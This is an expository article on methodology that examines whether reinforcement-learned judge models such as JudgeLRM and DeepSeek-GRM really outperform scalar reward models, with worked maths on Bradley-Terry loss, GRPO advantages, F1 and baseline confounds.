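# Baseline choice in papers claiming that reinforcement-learned judges beat scalar reward models

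## What the papers claim and what a fair comparison holds fixed

A reward model rates a language model's answers. Developers use the ratings to train the language model further, to pick the best of several answers, or to rank systems. Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks the better answer. People supply many of these labels. Developers also produce labels automatically, for instance by checking which of two solutions to a maths problem ends in the right number.

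For years the standard design was the scalar reward model, a language model with a numeric output head that gives each answer one score and writes no reasoning. In 2025 several research groups tried reinforcement-learned judges, which are language models that write out their reasoning about the answers before giving a verdict or scores. These judges learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numeric reward, here based on whether the judgment was correct. Several of the groups reported that their judges beat scalar reward models. How much of the improvement can be attributed to the reasoning depends on which scalar models they beat, because the judges and the scalar models usually differed in much more than the reasoning.

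### Two ways to learn from a preference pair

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes the usual way to build a scalar reward model.

According to this 2026 guide, developers build a scalar reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with a linear layer that turns the final hidden state into a single number. The model processes the prompt and one answer in one forward pass and outputs the score. Scoring is therefore pointwise, meaning that the model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins.

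The training loss goes back to a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

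The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BT} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes this as the default objective for reward modelling on preference pairs.

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 1, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the gap is −1, the probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. The size of the correction to the gap is one minus the probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Once the gap reaches 4, the correction is about 0.02, so further training on the pair changes the model very little. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence*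 (2026) warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality and recommends checking, among other things, how often the model ranks unseen pairs correctly.

A reinforcement-learned judge keeps the layer that predicts words. In the pairwise form it takes in the prompt and both answers together, generates a stretch of reasoning, and ends with a verdict such as "A". The preference pair contains no model reasoning to imitate, so the reward depends on the verdict alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, use the simplest version:

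$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The four papers whose claims follow below all feed their rewards into GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled outputs for the same input. The judge generates a group of judgments of one pair. Each judgment gets its reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

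$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for judgment $i$, $\mu$ is the group's mean reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards.

Each update then makes the words of above-average judgments more likely and those of below-average judgments less likely. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model keep training stable.

In a group of four judgments, three right and one wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.87. Each correct judgment gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.87 ≈ 0.58, and the wrong one gets (−1 − 0.5)/0.87 ≈ −1.73. Every word of the wrong judgment becomes less likely, including any sound remarks in it. If all four judgments are right, their advantages are zero and the pair being judged contributes nothing to the reward signal. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as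 1 and −1, since dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

The other papers vary this reward. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the DeepSeek-GRM models to write evaluation criteria and a critique, then give each answer a whole number from 1 to 10. The reward is 1 if the best answer gets strictly the highest number and −1 otherwise. The paper calls this pointwise because each answer gets its own number, although the model can read all the answers together. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and also tests a stricter rule that requires the right verdict in both orders of the two answers. *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 points for ranking the answers correctly or −1.5 for failing to, plus smaller amounts for correct formatting, closeness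 to the labelled scores, and a score gap at least as wide as the labelled one. That reward needs scores as labels, which a plain preference pair does not contain.

The simple correctness reward and the Bradley-Terry loss both need only a pair of responses and its label. Anyone with the data to train a pairwise judge this way can also train a scalar model on it, from the same starting network and without sampling long judgments. Lack of data therefore doesn't explain why a paper omits this comparison.

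### The four headline claims

Chen, Hu and colleagues claim that JudgeLRM consistently beats supervised generative judges, which learn to write verdicts by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and that its 7-billion-parameter (7B) version beats the much larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues claim that DeepSeek-GRM outperforms existing methods and models on various benchmarks, and that sampling more judgments can help more than training a bigger model. Chen, Li and colleagues claim that, on average over three benchmarks, RM-R1 outperforms much larger open models and proprietary ones by up to 4.9%. Whitehouse and colleagues claim that J1, trained at 8B and 70B, outperforms all other existing models of those sizes.

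Only some of these claims involve scalar reward models. The largest open model named in the RM-R1 abstract, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, is a scalar model, but the JudgeLRM claim doesn't involve any.

### What the benchmarks measure

Five benchmarks recur in these papers (JudgeLRM uses two others). All five test whether a model can find the better answer, and random guessing is right half the time on a single pair.

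RewardBench, the oldest benchmark in these comparisons, has about 3,000 prompts covering chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The best scalar models already score above 90% on it, which leaves little room for a judge to do better.

RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style. It has 1,327 samples in chat, safety, maths and code, each at three levels of difficulty, for roughly 4,000 comparisons. Chen, Li and colleagues' full RM-Bench results show that INF-ORM scores 91.8% on the easy level but 44.8% on the hard one, which is worse than guessing.

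RMB covers 49 everyday scenarios, 37 about helpfulness and 12 about harmlessness. Part of it consists of ordinary pairs of answers. In the other part, best-of-N, the model must pick the best of several answers to one prompt, so chance accuracy is well below 50%.

PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) has two halves that measure different abilities, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. PPE Preference measures agreement with human preferences, using 10,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. PPE Correctness contains 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with a checkable solution, in maths, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction following.

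JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Whitehouse and colleagues use the 350 pairs whose answers come from GPT-4o. With so few pairs, a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 350) ≈ 0.052, or about five points in either direction, so a lead of two or three points on JudgeBench alone is weak evidence that one judge is better.

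The choice of benchmarks in an average also affects the outcome. A judge that works through a maths problem before comparing two solutions is most likely to gain on maths and code. Chen, Li and colleagues call RM-Bench the most reasoning-intensive of their three tests.

### What a comparison can match

The margin is the judge's score minus the rival's, in percentage points. The rival is either a matched control or a public baseline. A matched control is a model the authors train from the same base model and on the same preference data as the judge. A public baseline is a released model with its own base model and data, whose score the authors measure again or copy from another paper. With a public baseline, up to six things may differ between it and the judge at once.

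The base model is the network before judge training. Suppose one base model picks the better answer 75% of the time when prompted, and another does so 65% of the time. A judge built on the first starts with a ten-point lead over a scalar model built on the second, and that lead has nothing to do with reasoning. Real differences can be similar in size. Chen, Li and colleagues trained two 14B judges on the same preference data, one from an ordinary instruction-following Qwen model and the other from a Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In their main results table, the second scores 5.4 points higher on RM-Bench (81.5 vs. 76.1).

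Parameter count can mislead in both directions. If a 70B judge beats a 27B scalar model, size may explain the whole margin. Authors more often stress that a judge beats a much larger model, but the size gap makes the win more impressive only if scalar models improve with size, and the public ones often do not. In the RM-R1 main results, InternLM2's 7B scalar model averages 73.9 and its 20B model 73.6, while an 8B scalar model from Skywork (77.5) scores higher than Nvidia's 340B Nemotron-4 (77.1).

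Preference data differ in quantity, subject and cleanliness. Chen, Li and colleagues examined a popular training set of 80,000 pairs from Skywork. In one source, which made up about 30% of the set, the rejected answers consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers lacked, so they dropped that source. A scalar model trained on the full set could learn to spot the marker and gain little else from those pairs, and a judge trained on the cleaned set might then beat it through better data alone. Data can also bias the comparison in the other direction. If a public scalar model was trained on some of the test prompts, its score is too high and the comparison understates the judge's advantage. Chen, Li and colleagues flag possible contamination of this kind in their RewardBench results.

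A fair comparison also accounts for extra supervision, which is anything the judge learns from beyond the labels. Before reinforcement learning, the RM-R1 judges that start from ordinary instruction-following models are trained to imitate written reasoning about just under 9,000 pairs. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts of this reasoning. About a quarter were incorrect, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote those with access to the right answer. A scalar model outputs only a number, so it can't be trained to write such reasoning, and a comparison on "the same data" can still give the extra supervision only to the judge. A reasonable remedy is to take the judge after it has imitated the reasoning, replace its word-predicting layer with a numeric head, and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same pairs. The scalar model then inherits whatever the imitation added to the network.

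Inference compute is the work a model does per judgment. A scalar model needs two forward passes to judge a pair. A pairwise J1 judge writes around 500 tokens (word pieces), each of which takes its own pass. Voting@k combines k sampled judgments of the same question into one, so voting@32 with such a judge generates about 32 × 500 = 16,000 tokens. The extra samples can change which model scores higher. In Liu and colleagues' voting results, DeepSeek-GRM-27B averages 67.9 with one sample, 2.6 points below the scalar Nemotron-4-340B's 70.5, and 71.0 with 32 samples, 0.5 points above it. A scalar model returns the same score on every run, so it cannot gain from voting, but it could use similar compute by having a larger base model or averaging several separately trained copies. Requiring equal compute is probably too strict for most purposes, but readers need to know how many samples produced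 each score.

The last item, the scoring protocol, can change a result more than any of the others. Many pairwise judges favour answers in one position, either first or second, so some benchmarks use position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1-Llama-8B scores 59.2% on PPE Correctness in one order, 58.4% in the other, and 39.1% when both must be right. Order doesn't affect a scalar model, which scores each answer separately. Against a hypothetical scalar model with 55% accuracy, this judge would win by 4.2 points in the first order but lose by 15.9 on position-consistent accuracy. The treatment of ties also matters for judges that give whole-number scores, since two answers can easily get the same score. A tie counted as an error earns the judge no credit, while one broken at random earns half credit on average.

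### Three questions that need different rivals

The question determines how many of the six things a comparison must match. Suppose a reinforcement-learned judge and three rivals are tested on the same benchmark under the same protocol, and the judge scores 80%. The scores in this table are invented.

| Question | Rival it needs | Rival's score | Judge's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does reasoning help? | Matched scalar control | 79 | +1 |
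| Does reinforcement learning help? | Matched supervised generative judge | 76 | +4 |
| Which released model is best? | Strongest public baseline | 83 | −3 |

The same judge can have all three margins. The +4 alone shows that reinforcement learning is a better way to train a judge that writes, but not whether having the judge write is worthwhile. Reporting only the −3 may undersell a good method that started from a weak base model.

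The judge differs from the matched scalar model in both training method and output, so the +1 difference reflects both changes. Isolating the effect of reasoning requires another baseline, a judge trained the same way but giving its verdict without reasoning. The comparison with the matched supervised judge must also account for extra supervision. If only the reinforcement-learned judge was trained on a stronger model's reasoning, part of the +4 comes from that reasoning.

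A comparison to find the best released model can let training differ in every respect, but it must use the same test for each model and include the strongest available rival, which changes quickly as new scalar models appear. Some claims are narrower. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026), in their conference poster for *J1*, claim the best result among models of the same family and size, which controls for two of the six items but lets the preference data vary. A win over a general-purpose reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 also helps answer which released model is best. It can show that a small specialised judge is good value, but DeepSeek-R1 also writes out its reasoning and was trained partly with reinforcement learning, so the result cannot show whether written reasoning or reinforcement learning improves on a scalar score.

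## JudgeLRM: compared with supervised judges and no scalar reward model

Chen, Hu and colleagues posted the JudgeLRM paper on 31 March 2025 and revised it on 20 August. The results below come from the March version, which presents two judges, JudgeLRM-3B and JudgeLRM-7B. The judges start from Alibaba's instruction-following models Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and are trained only by reinforcement learning, without first being trained to imitate written reasoning.

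JudgeLRM's training data come from JudgeLM, an older project that released a dataset and a family of supervised judges. The training set has 100,000 examples, each with a question, two answers and GPT-4's scores for both. JudgeLRM makes one pass through them, writing out its reasoning for each example and then giving each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The reward adds up four terms:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{relation}} + r_{\text{absolute}} + r_{\text{confidence}}$$

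Correct formatting earns 1 point. The relation term gives 2 points for a correct ranking and −1.5 for an incorrect one. The absolute term gives 1 point if both scores match GPT-4's exactly, or 0.6 if the ranking is correct and the errors in the two scores add up to no more than 2. The confidence term adds 0.2 for a correct ranking with a wide enough gap between the scores.

In one example from Chen, Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 4, and JudgeLRM-3B scored them 7 and 3. The reward for that output would be 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8, out of a possible 4.2. Scores of 6 and 3 would earn only 3, because the errors add up to 3 and the gap is too narrow. Scores of 3 and 7, which reverse the order, would earn 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

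A matched scalar control could have learned from the same data by treating the answer GPT-4 scored higher as preferred. It could also have learned to predict GPT-4's scores directly, which would have given it the same information as the absolute and confidence terms.

### The test sets and the rivals

Chen, Hu and colleagues test on two sets. The JudgeLM test set has 5,000 pairs of answers labeled by GPT-4, so it measures how well a judge predicts GPT-4's judgments. The PandaLM test set has about 1,000 pairs labeled by people. In both sets, either answer can win or the two can tie.

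Some PandaLM pairs are crude by current standards. In one, a 6.7B Cerebras-GPT model answers a request for notes on American history by repeating that the country's history is "tumultuous", while a Pythia model lists dated events. Choosing between those answers is a different task from finding a subtle error in a fluent answer.

The rivals fall into three groups:

- general-purpose models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1
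- specialised judges: PandaLM (7B and 70B), Auto-J (13B) and JudgeLM (7B, 13B and 33B)
- the two Qwen2.5 starting models, both as released and after supervised fine-tuning on the JudgeLM training set

None of these baselines is a scalar reward model, so JudgeLRM can't support a claim that reinforcement-learned judges beat scalar models. It comes close to making that claim in its introduction, which describes judgment as "inherently a reasoning-intensive task, not merely a scoring exercise". Comparison with a model that outputs only a score would have been the obvious way to test that description.

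Scalar reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so they would lose accuracy on tied pairs. This is only a small obstacle to including one as a baseline. JudgeLRM also reports PandaLM results without the ties, which make up about 10% of the set, and a scalar model could have been compared fairly on the remaining pairs.

### Margins over the public models

Some of the public rivals are weak. JudgeLRM-3B beats GPT-4 on PandaLM by 77.68 − 66.47 = 11.21 points of agreement, the share of pairs on which the judge picks the labelled outcome. But the GPT-4 figure comes from an older paper, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct already reaches 68.50 before any judge training. (GPT-4 does keep a lead over that untrained model on F1, a second metric explained below.)

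JudgeLRM-7B has only a small advantage over DeepSeek-R1. The abstract gives it as 2.79% in F1, but the difference in the main results table is 2.57 points (75.05 versus 72.48). DeepSeek-R1 is slightly ahead on agreement, 78.67 to 78.28. Without the tied pairs, the F1 advantage shrinks to 0.09 points (83.47 versus 83.38), so nearly all of it depends on how the two models handle ties.

JudgeLM is a more interesting comparison because it was trained on the same dataset as JudgeLRM. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, 2025) reports agreement of over 90% between the model and the teacher whose judgments it imitates. However, JudgeLM has a different base model, which a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists as LLaMA, an older Meta model family.

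The fine-tuned Qwen model makes it possible to estimate how much the newer base contributes. These are the 7B agreement scores on PandaLM from the main results table:

| Judge | Base model | Training | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | LLaMA | Supervised | 65.07 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5 | Supervised | 73.57 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5 | Reinforcement learning | 78.28 |

JudgeLRM-7B beats JudgeLM-7B by 13.21 points. Supervised training on Qwen2.5, without any reinforcement learning, already raises the score from JudgeLM-7B's 65.07 to 73.57, a gain of 8.50 points. The two supervised recipes may differ in more than the base model, so the split is rough, but about two thirds of the margin over this public baseline probably doesn't come from the method the paper proposes.

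On JudgeLM's test set, the 33B and 13B JudgeLM models score 89.03 and 84.33 on agreement, both higher than JudgeLRM-7B's 83.74. This conflicts with the abstract's statement that JudgeLRM models "consistently outperform" supervised ones, unless the claim covers only models of similar size.

### The matched supervised control

The fine-tuned Qwen models are the best comparison in the paper because they share JudgeLRM's base models, sizes and training questions. The margins below come from the main results table.

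| Size and test set | Agreement margin | F1 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, JudgeLM | 83.72 − 83.58 = 0.14 | 84.61 − 75.05 = 9.56 |
| 7B, JudgeLM | 83.74 − 82.00 = 1.74 | 84.73 − 83.06 = 1.67 |
| 3B, PandaLM | 77.68 − 70.57 = 7.11 | 72.12 − 66.10 = 6.02 |
| 7B, PandaLM | 78.28 − 73.57 = 4.71 | 75.05 − 67.98 = 7.07 |

All eight margins favour JudgeLRM. The first row looks odd because the two 3B judges agree with GPT-4 almost equally often on JudgeLM, yet their F1 scores are almost ten points apart.

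F1 combines precision and recall. For a given outcome, such as a tie, precision is the share of the judge's tie verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of real ties that the judge finds. F1 is then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With three outcomes, researchers commonly calculate F1 for each and take the unweighted average. A rare outcome then counts as much as a common one, so two judges with the same agreement rate can have very different F1 scores.

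In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, the first answer wins 45, the second wins 45 and 10 are ties. Judge A never predicts a tie. It gets 42 of each kind of win right and splits the ties evenly between the two answers. Its agreement is 84%, and its F1 is 0.88 for each kind of win and 0 for ties, an average of 0.59. Judge B gets 38 of each kind of win and 8 of the 10 ties right, so its agreement is also 84%. If it wrongly calls two wins of each kind a tie and splits its two missed ties evenly, its F1 is 0.85 for each kind of win and 0.73 for ties, an average of 0.81.

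When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a small reward for longer reasoning, JudgeLRM-7B's agreement on PandaLM stayed at 78.28, but its F1 fell from 75.05 to 71.34.

The 9.56 margin probably comes from a mismatch in scoring between the 3B control and the neighbouring rows. In the JudgeLM columns, the F1 formula applied to the printed precision and recall gives the printed F1 for both JudgeLRM models, both untuned Qwen models and the 7B control. For the 3B control it gives 75.68, but the table has 75.05. Scores for a single outcome always satisfy the formula, whereas averages over three outcomes satisfy it only by coincidence. The control's precision (75.25) and recall (76.12) are also far below its agreement (83.58), as one would expect if a poor score on rare ties pulled the averages down. The paper's description of its metrics neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

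JudgeLRM reports an average F1 improvement of 8.14% over supervised models of the same size. But the four F1 margins in the table (9.56, 1.67, 6.02 and 7.07) average 6.08 points, and the relative improvements average about 8.6%. Without the doubtful 3B figure, the remaining three margins average 4.92 points.

Agreement avoids the averaging problem, and its four margins average 3.43 points. Reinforcement learning adds little on the JudgeLM test set, where the labels come from the same source as the training data. With 5,000 pairs, a score near 84% has a 95% margin of error of about one point, so the 0.14-point gain there is indistinguishable from zero. On PandaLM's human labels, the gains are 4.71 and 7.11 points, which is decent evidence that JudgeLRM transfers better to human preferences than its supervised counterpart.

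### What the supervised control learned to write

The better transfer could come from reinforcement learning or from reasoning before the verdict, because the control seems to lack both. In the response that Chen, Hu and colleagues print for the American history pair, the control gives its scores, "5,5", and then a short explanation. GPT-4's judgments in the JudgeLM data have the same layout, so the control was trained on explanations as well as scores. But a language model writes from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't influence them.

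Two further controls, both missing from the March version, would separate the causes. One is a supervised judge that learns to write its explanation before its scores, which would require little more than reordering GPT-4's text. The other is a judge trained by reinforcement learning to give its scores immediately.

More than half of JudgeLRM-7B's advantage over the supervised control on PandaLM depends on rewarding the judge for matching GPT-4's numbers, in addition to ranking the answers correctly. Without the absolute and confidence terms in the reward, its agreement falls to 75.78 and its F1 to 70.36, which reduces its margins over the control to 2.21 (75.78 − 73.57) and 2.38 (70.36 − 67.98).

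The paper's most direct evidence for reasoning is a breakdown of PandaLM into five categories. GPT-4 rated how much reasoning each pair needed, and the researchers compared those ratings with JudgeLRM-7B's F1 gain over the supervised control:

| Category | Pairs needing reasoning | F1 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 6.67% | −0.02 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.54% | 1.72 |
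| Search and information retrieval | 18.52% | 2.30 |
| Life utility | 24.21% | 4.26 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.72% | 4.49 |

The gain rises steadily with the need for reasoning, as expected if the written reasoning helps. But the trend rests on only five data points, and the categories differ in subject as well as difficulty. It also can't show how a scalar model would do on the same pairs, since such a model might fall behind in the last two categories or might pick up the same cues within its forward pass.

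JudgeLRM also remains sensitive to the order of the answers. When Chen, Hu and colleagues swapped them, JudgeLRM-7B gave the same verdict on 84.50% of JudgeLM pairs, up from 77.11% for the untuned Qwen model but below the 100% that a scalar reward model would reach.

### JudgeLRM beside scalar models

The missing comparison appeared in a rival paper. Chen, Li and colleagues included JudgeLRM in the main results table for RM-R1, alongside nine public scalar models. It scored 75.2 on RewardBench, 64.7 on RM-Bench and 53.1 on RMB, for an average of 64.3. All nine scalar models have a higher average. A selection shows the range:

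| Scalar model | Average | JudgeLRM's margin |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM-RM-70B | 66.5 | −2.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 72.3 | −8.0 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73.9 | −9.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | −13.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.8 | −14.5 |

Size doesn't explain the deficit, since three of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, though the RM-R1 table doesn't list JudgeLRM's size. JudgeLRM beats a scalar model only once, on RM-Bench, where it scores 64.7 and SteerLM scores 52.5.

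This is a clear loss for JudgeLRM if you are choosing a released model, but it is much weaker evidence about reasoning, because the scalar models differ from JudgeLRM in base model and preference data. JudgeLRM learned only from GPT-4's scores in the JudgeLM set, and its whole-number scores can produce ties on benchmarks that always have a winner. RM-R1's own judge built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also reasons before its verdict and averages 73.9, so JudgeLRM's training data and recipe are more likely causes of the loss than the reasoning itself.

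## DeepSeek-GRM: scalar models retrained on the same base model

Liu and colleagues compared their judge with scalar models trained from the same base model, which the JudgeLRM paper did not do. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM-27B (GRM stands for generative reward model), is built on Gemma-2-27B, Google's open 27-billion-parameter model. They also trained four baselines from Gemma-2-27B. With one judgment per question, the judge beats the best baseline by 0.9 points on average across four benchmarks, but the lead disappears when the average excludes the RMB benchmark.

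### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues call their training method Self-Principled Critique Tuning (SPCT). The judge first writes its own "principles", which are criteria for judging answers to one particular question. It then writes a critique and scores the answers out of 10.

DeepSeek's model card for its judge includes a sample prompt. It lists four general criteria (following instructions, usefulness, detail and relevance) and tells the model to add criteria specific to the question, weight them, compare the answers and print the scores. One sample question asks for an Excel formula and comes with three answers, which the judge reads together. DeepSeek observes that the criteria stay short and fairly fixed for simple questions with two answers and become more detailed when there are four or more.

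The first training stage is rejective fine-tuning. A separate model, DeepSeek-V2.5-0906, writes several judgments of each item in the preference data. The researchers discard judgments whose scores favour the wrong answer, along with items the model gets right every time, since those are too easy to be of much use in training. They also collect some judgments using prompts that reveal the better answer. These hints produce usable examples for hard items, but the model can then skip working out the answer, and Liu and colleagues noticed such shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. They then train Gemma on the remaining 186,000 judgments and 1.07 million general instruction examples, which pair ordinary requests with written replies.

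The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 samples. To earn the reward, the judge must score the best answer strictly higher than all the others. If the second of three answers is the best and the judge scores them 6, 8 and 8, it doesn't earn the reward because of the tie. The reward doesn't depend on the principles or the critique, so training makes any principle that tends to come before a correct ranking more likely.

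The other two parts of the method apply when the judge is in use. Voting samples several judgments of the same question and adds up each answer's scores. Suppose four judgments give answers A and B the scores (8, 6), (7, 7), (8, 7) and (3, 8). The totals are 26 and 28, so B wins, even though A scored higher in two judgments and B in only one. Adding scores preserves how strongly each judgment favoured an answer. It also makes ties rarer, because with 32 judgments an answer's total can be anything from 32 to 320.

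A single bad judgment can decide the vote, as in the example above, so Liu and colleagues trained a meta reward model, a second 27B model that reads a judgment and estimates the probability that it is correct. Only the judgments with the highest estimates count in the vote. If the meta reward model filtered out the (3, 8) judgment, A would win by 23 to 20. The meta reward model has a numeric output head and writes no reasoning, so it is itself a scalar model, but it rates judgments instead of answers.

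### The four retrained rivals

The rivals differ in what they read and what they output:

- DeepSeek-BTRM-27B is an ordinary scalar reward model that learns with the Bradley-Terry objective.
- DeepSeek-PairRM-27B reads two answers together and outputs a number that indicates which is better. It writes nothing.
- CLoud-Gemma-2-27B follows an earlier design known as critique-out-loud. It writes a critique of one answer, and a numeric head then turns the answer and critique into a score.
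- LLM-as-a-Judge writes out its reasoning about two answers and names the better one.

BTRM is the closest thing to the matched scalar control that JudgeLRM needed. PairRM is also useful because, like DeepSeek-GRM and unlike BTRM, it processes competing answers together. If DeepSeek-GRM beat BTRM but not PairRM, its advantage over BTRM might come from processing the answers together rather than from reasoning.

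According to DeepSeek, the "LLM-as-a-Judge" baseline also went through SPCT, including principle generation, although the name usually refers to a general-purpose model that is only prompted to compare answers. The baseline therefore differs from DeepSeek-GRM mainly in the form of its verdict, so DeepSeek-GRM's 2.1-point margin over it (69.9 − 67.8) can't measure the benefit of reinforcement learning.

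DeepSeek-GRM-27B-RFT, the judge after rejective fine-tuning but before reinforcement learning, is the better control for that purpose. It is a matched supervised generative judge and averages 68.8.

### What "compatible" leaves out

Liu and colleagues write that they trained the baseline models with "all compatible training data". The judge's training data have several parts, and a model that outputs only a number can't use all of them.

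BTRM and PairRM can learn from any labelled pair of answers. They can therefore train on the open sources of the judge's preference data, which include UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2-Preference, OffsetBias and the Skywork set of 80,000 pairs, and on pairs of right and wrong solutions from the maths dataset MATH. The judge can also learn from single answers marked right or wrong, but a Bradley-Terry loss can't use these because it needs two answers to compare.

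The larger omissions come from the fine-tuning stage. A numeric head can't learn to write the 186,000 principles and critiques or the replies to the 1.07 million general instructions, which make up 1,070/(1,070 + 186) ≈ 85% of the fine-tuning examples. CLoud can use the general instructions because it keeps a layer that predicts words.

In Liu and colleagues' ablations, removing the general instructions lowers the fine-tuned judge's average the most, by 5.5 points, from 68.8 to 63.3. Removing the sampled judgments lowers it by 2.7 points, to 66.1. The BTRM average of 68.6 is 0.2 points below the complete fine-tuned judge but 5.3 points above the version without general instructions.

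This result doesn't justify adding 5.5 points to BTRM's score, because some of the loss probably comes from failures that a scalar model can't have. A judge that has trouble following instructions may write muddled critiques or fail to print valid scores. The rest of the loss may reflect a lack of knowledge about what a good reply looks like, and that knowledge would help a scalar model too.

DeepSeek gives the judge's base as Gemma-2-27B, Google's name for the pretrained model. Skywork built its public scalar model of the same size, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on gemma-2-27b-it, which Google had already trained to follow instructions. If BTRM started from the pretrained version and was not trained on the general instructions, it had to learn to rate replies without first being trained to write them.

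Still, the Skywork model doesn't show that an instruction-tuned start would have closed the gap. In Liu and colleagues' results, it scores about 94 on RewardBench, some 12 points above BTRM, but only about 57 on each half of PPE, and its average of about 67 is lower than BTRM's. The two models were also trained on different preference data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the starting network.

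Liu and colleagues could have put a numeric head on DeepSeek-GRM-27B-RFT, which had already learned from the general instructions and sampled judgments, and trained it on the preference pairs. They did not run this simple control. CLoud comes closest to it, and its average of 68.7 is almost the same as BTRM's. This is some evidence that the instructions wouldn't have helped BTRM much, although CLoud's scores also depend on its own critiques, which may be wrong.

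### One judgment per question

DeepSeek publishes the following results. "Greedy" means that the judge writes one judgment and always chooses the most likely next word.

| Model | Average | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 67.8 | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | 68.6 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
| CLoud-Gemma-2-27B | 68.7 | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 |
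| DeepSeek-PairRM-27B | 69.0 | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, greedy | 69.9 | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes | 71.0 | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B, 32 votes and meta reward model | 72.8 | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 |

The greedy judge averages 69.9, which is 0.9 points above PairRM (69.0) and 1.3 above BTRM (68.6). Both margins average out much larger gains and losses on individual benchmarks. The judge scores 4.3 points higher than BTRM on RewardBench and 11.1 higher on RMB, but 3.6 lower on PPE Preference and 6.9 lower on PPE Correctness.

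Dropping one benchmark at a time shows how much the ranking owes to each. Without RMB, BTRM averages (81.7 + 68.3 + 66.7)/3 = 72.2 and the judge averages (86.0 + 64.7 + 59.8)/3 = 70.2. The same calculation for the other benchmarks and rivals, from the scores above, gives:

| Benchmark dropped | BTRM | CLoud | PairRM | Greedy judge | Judge's margin over the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 68.7 | 69.0 | 69.9 | +0.9 |
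| RewardBench | 64.3 | 64.3 | 62.9 | 64.5 | +0.2 |
| PPE Preference | 68.8 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 71.6 | +1.6 |
| PPE Correctness | 69.3 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 73.2 | +2.4 |
| RMB | 72.2 | 70.5 | 72.6 | 70.2 | −2.4 |

Without RMB, the judge drops from first to last among these four models, and its 0.9-point lead becomes a 2.4-point deficit. There is no good reason either to exclude RMB or to weight all four benchmarks equally, so a lead that depends on that choice doesn't establish that one kind of model is better.

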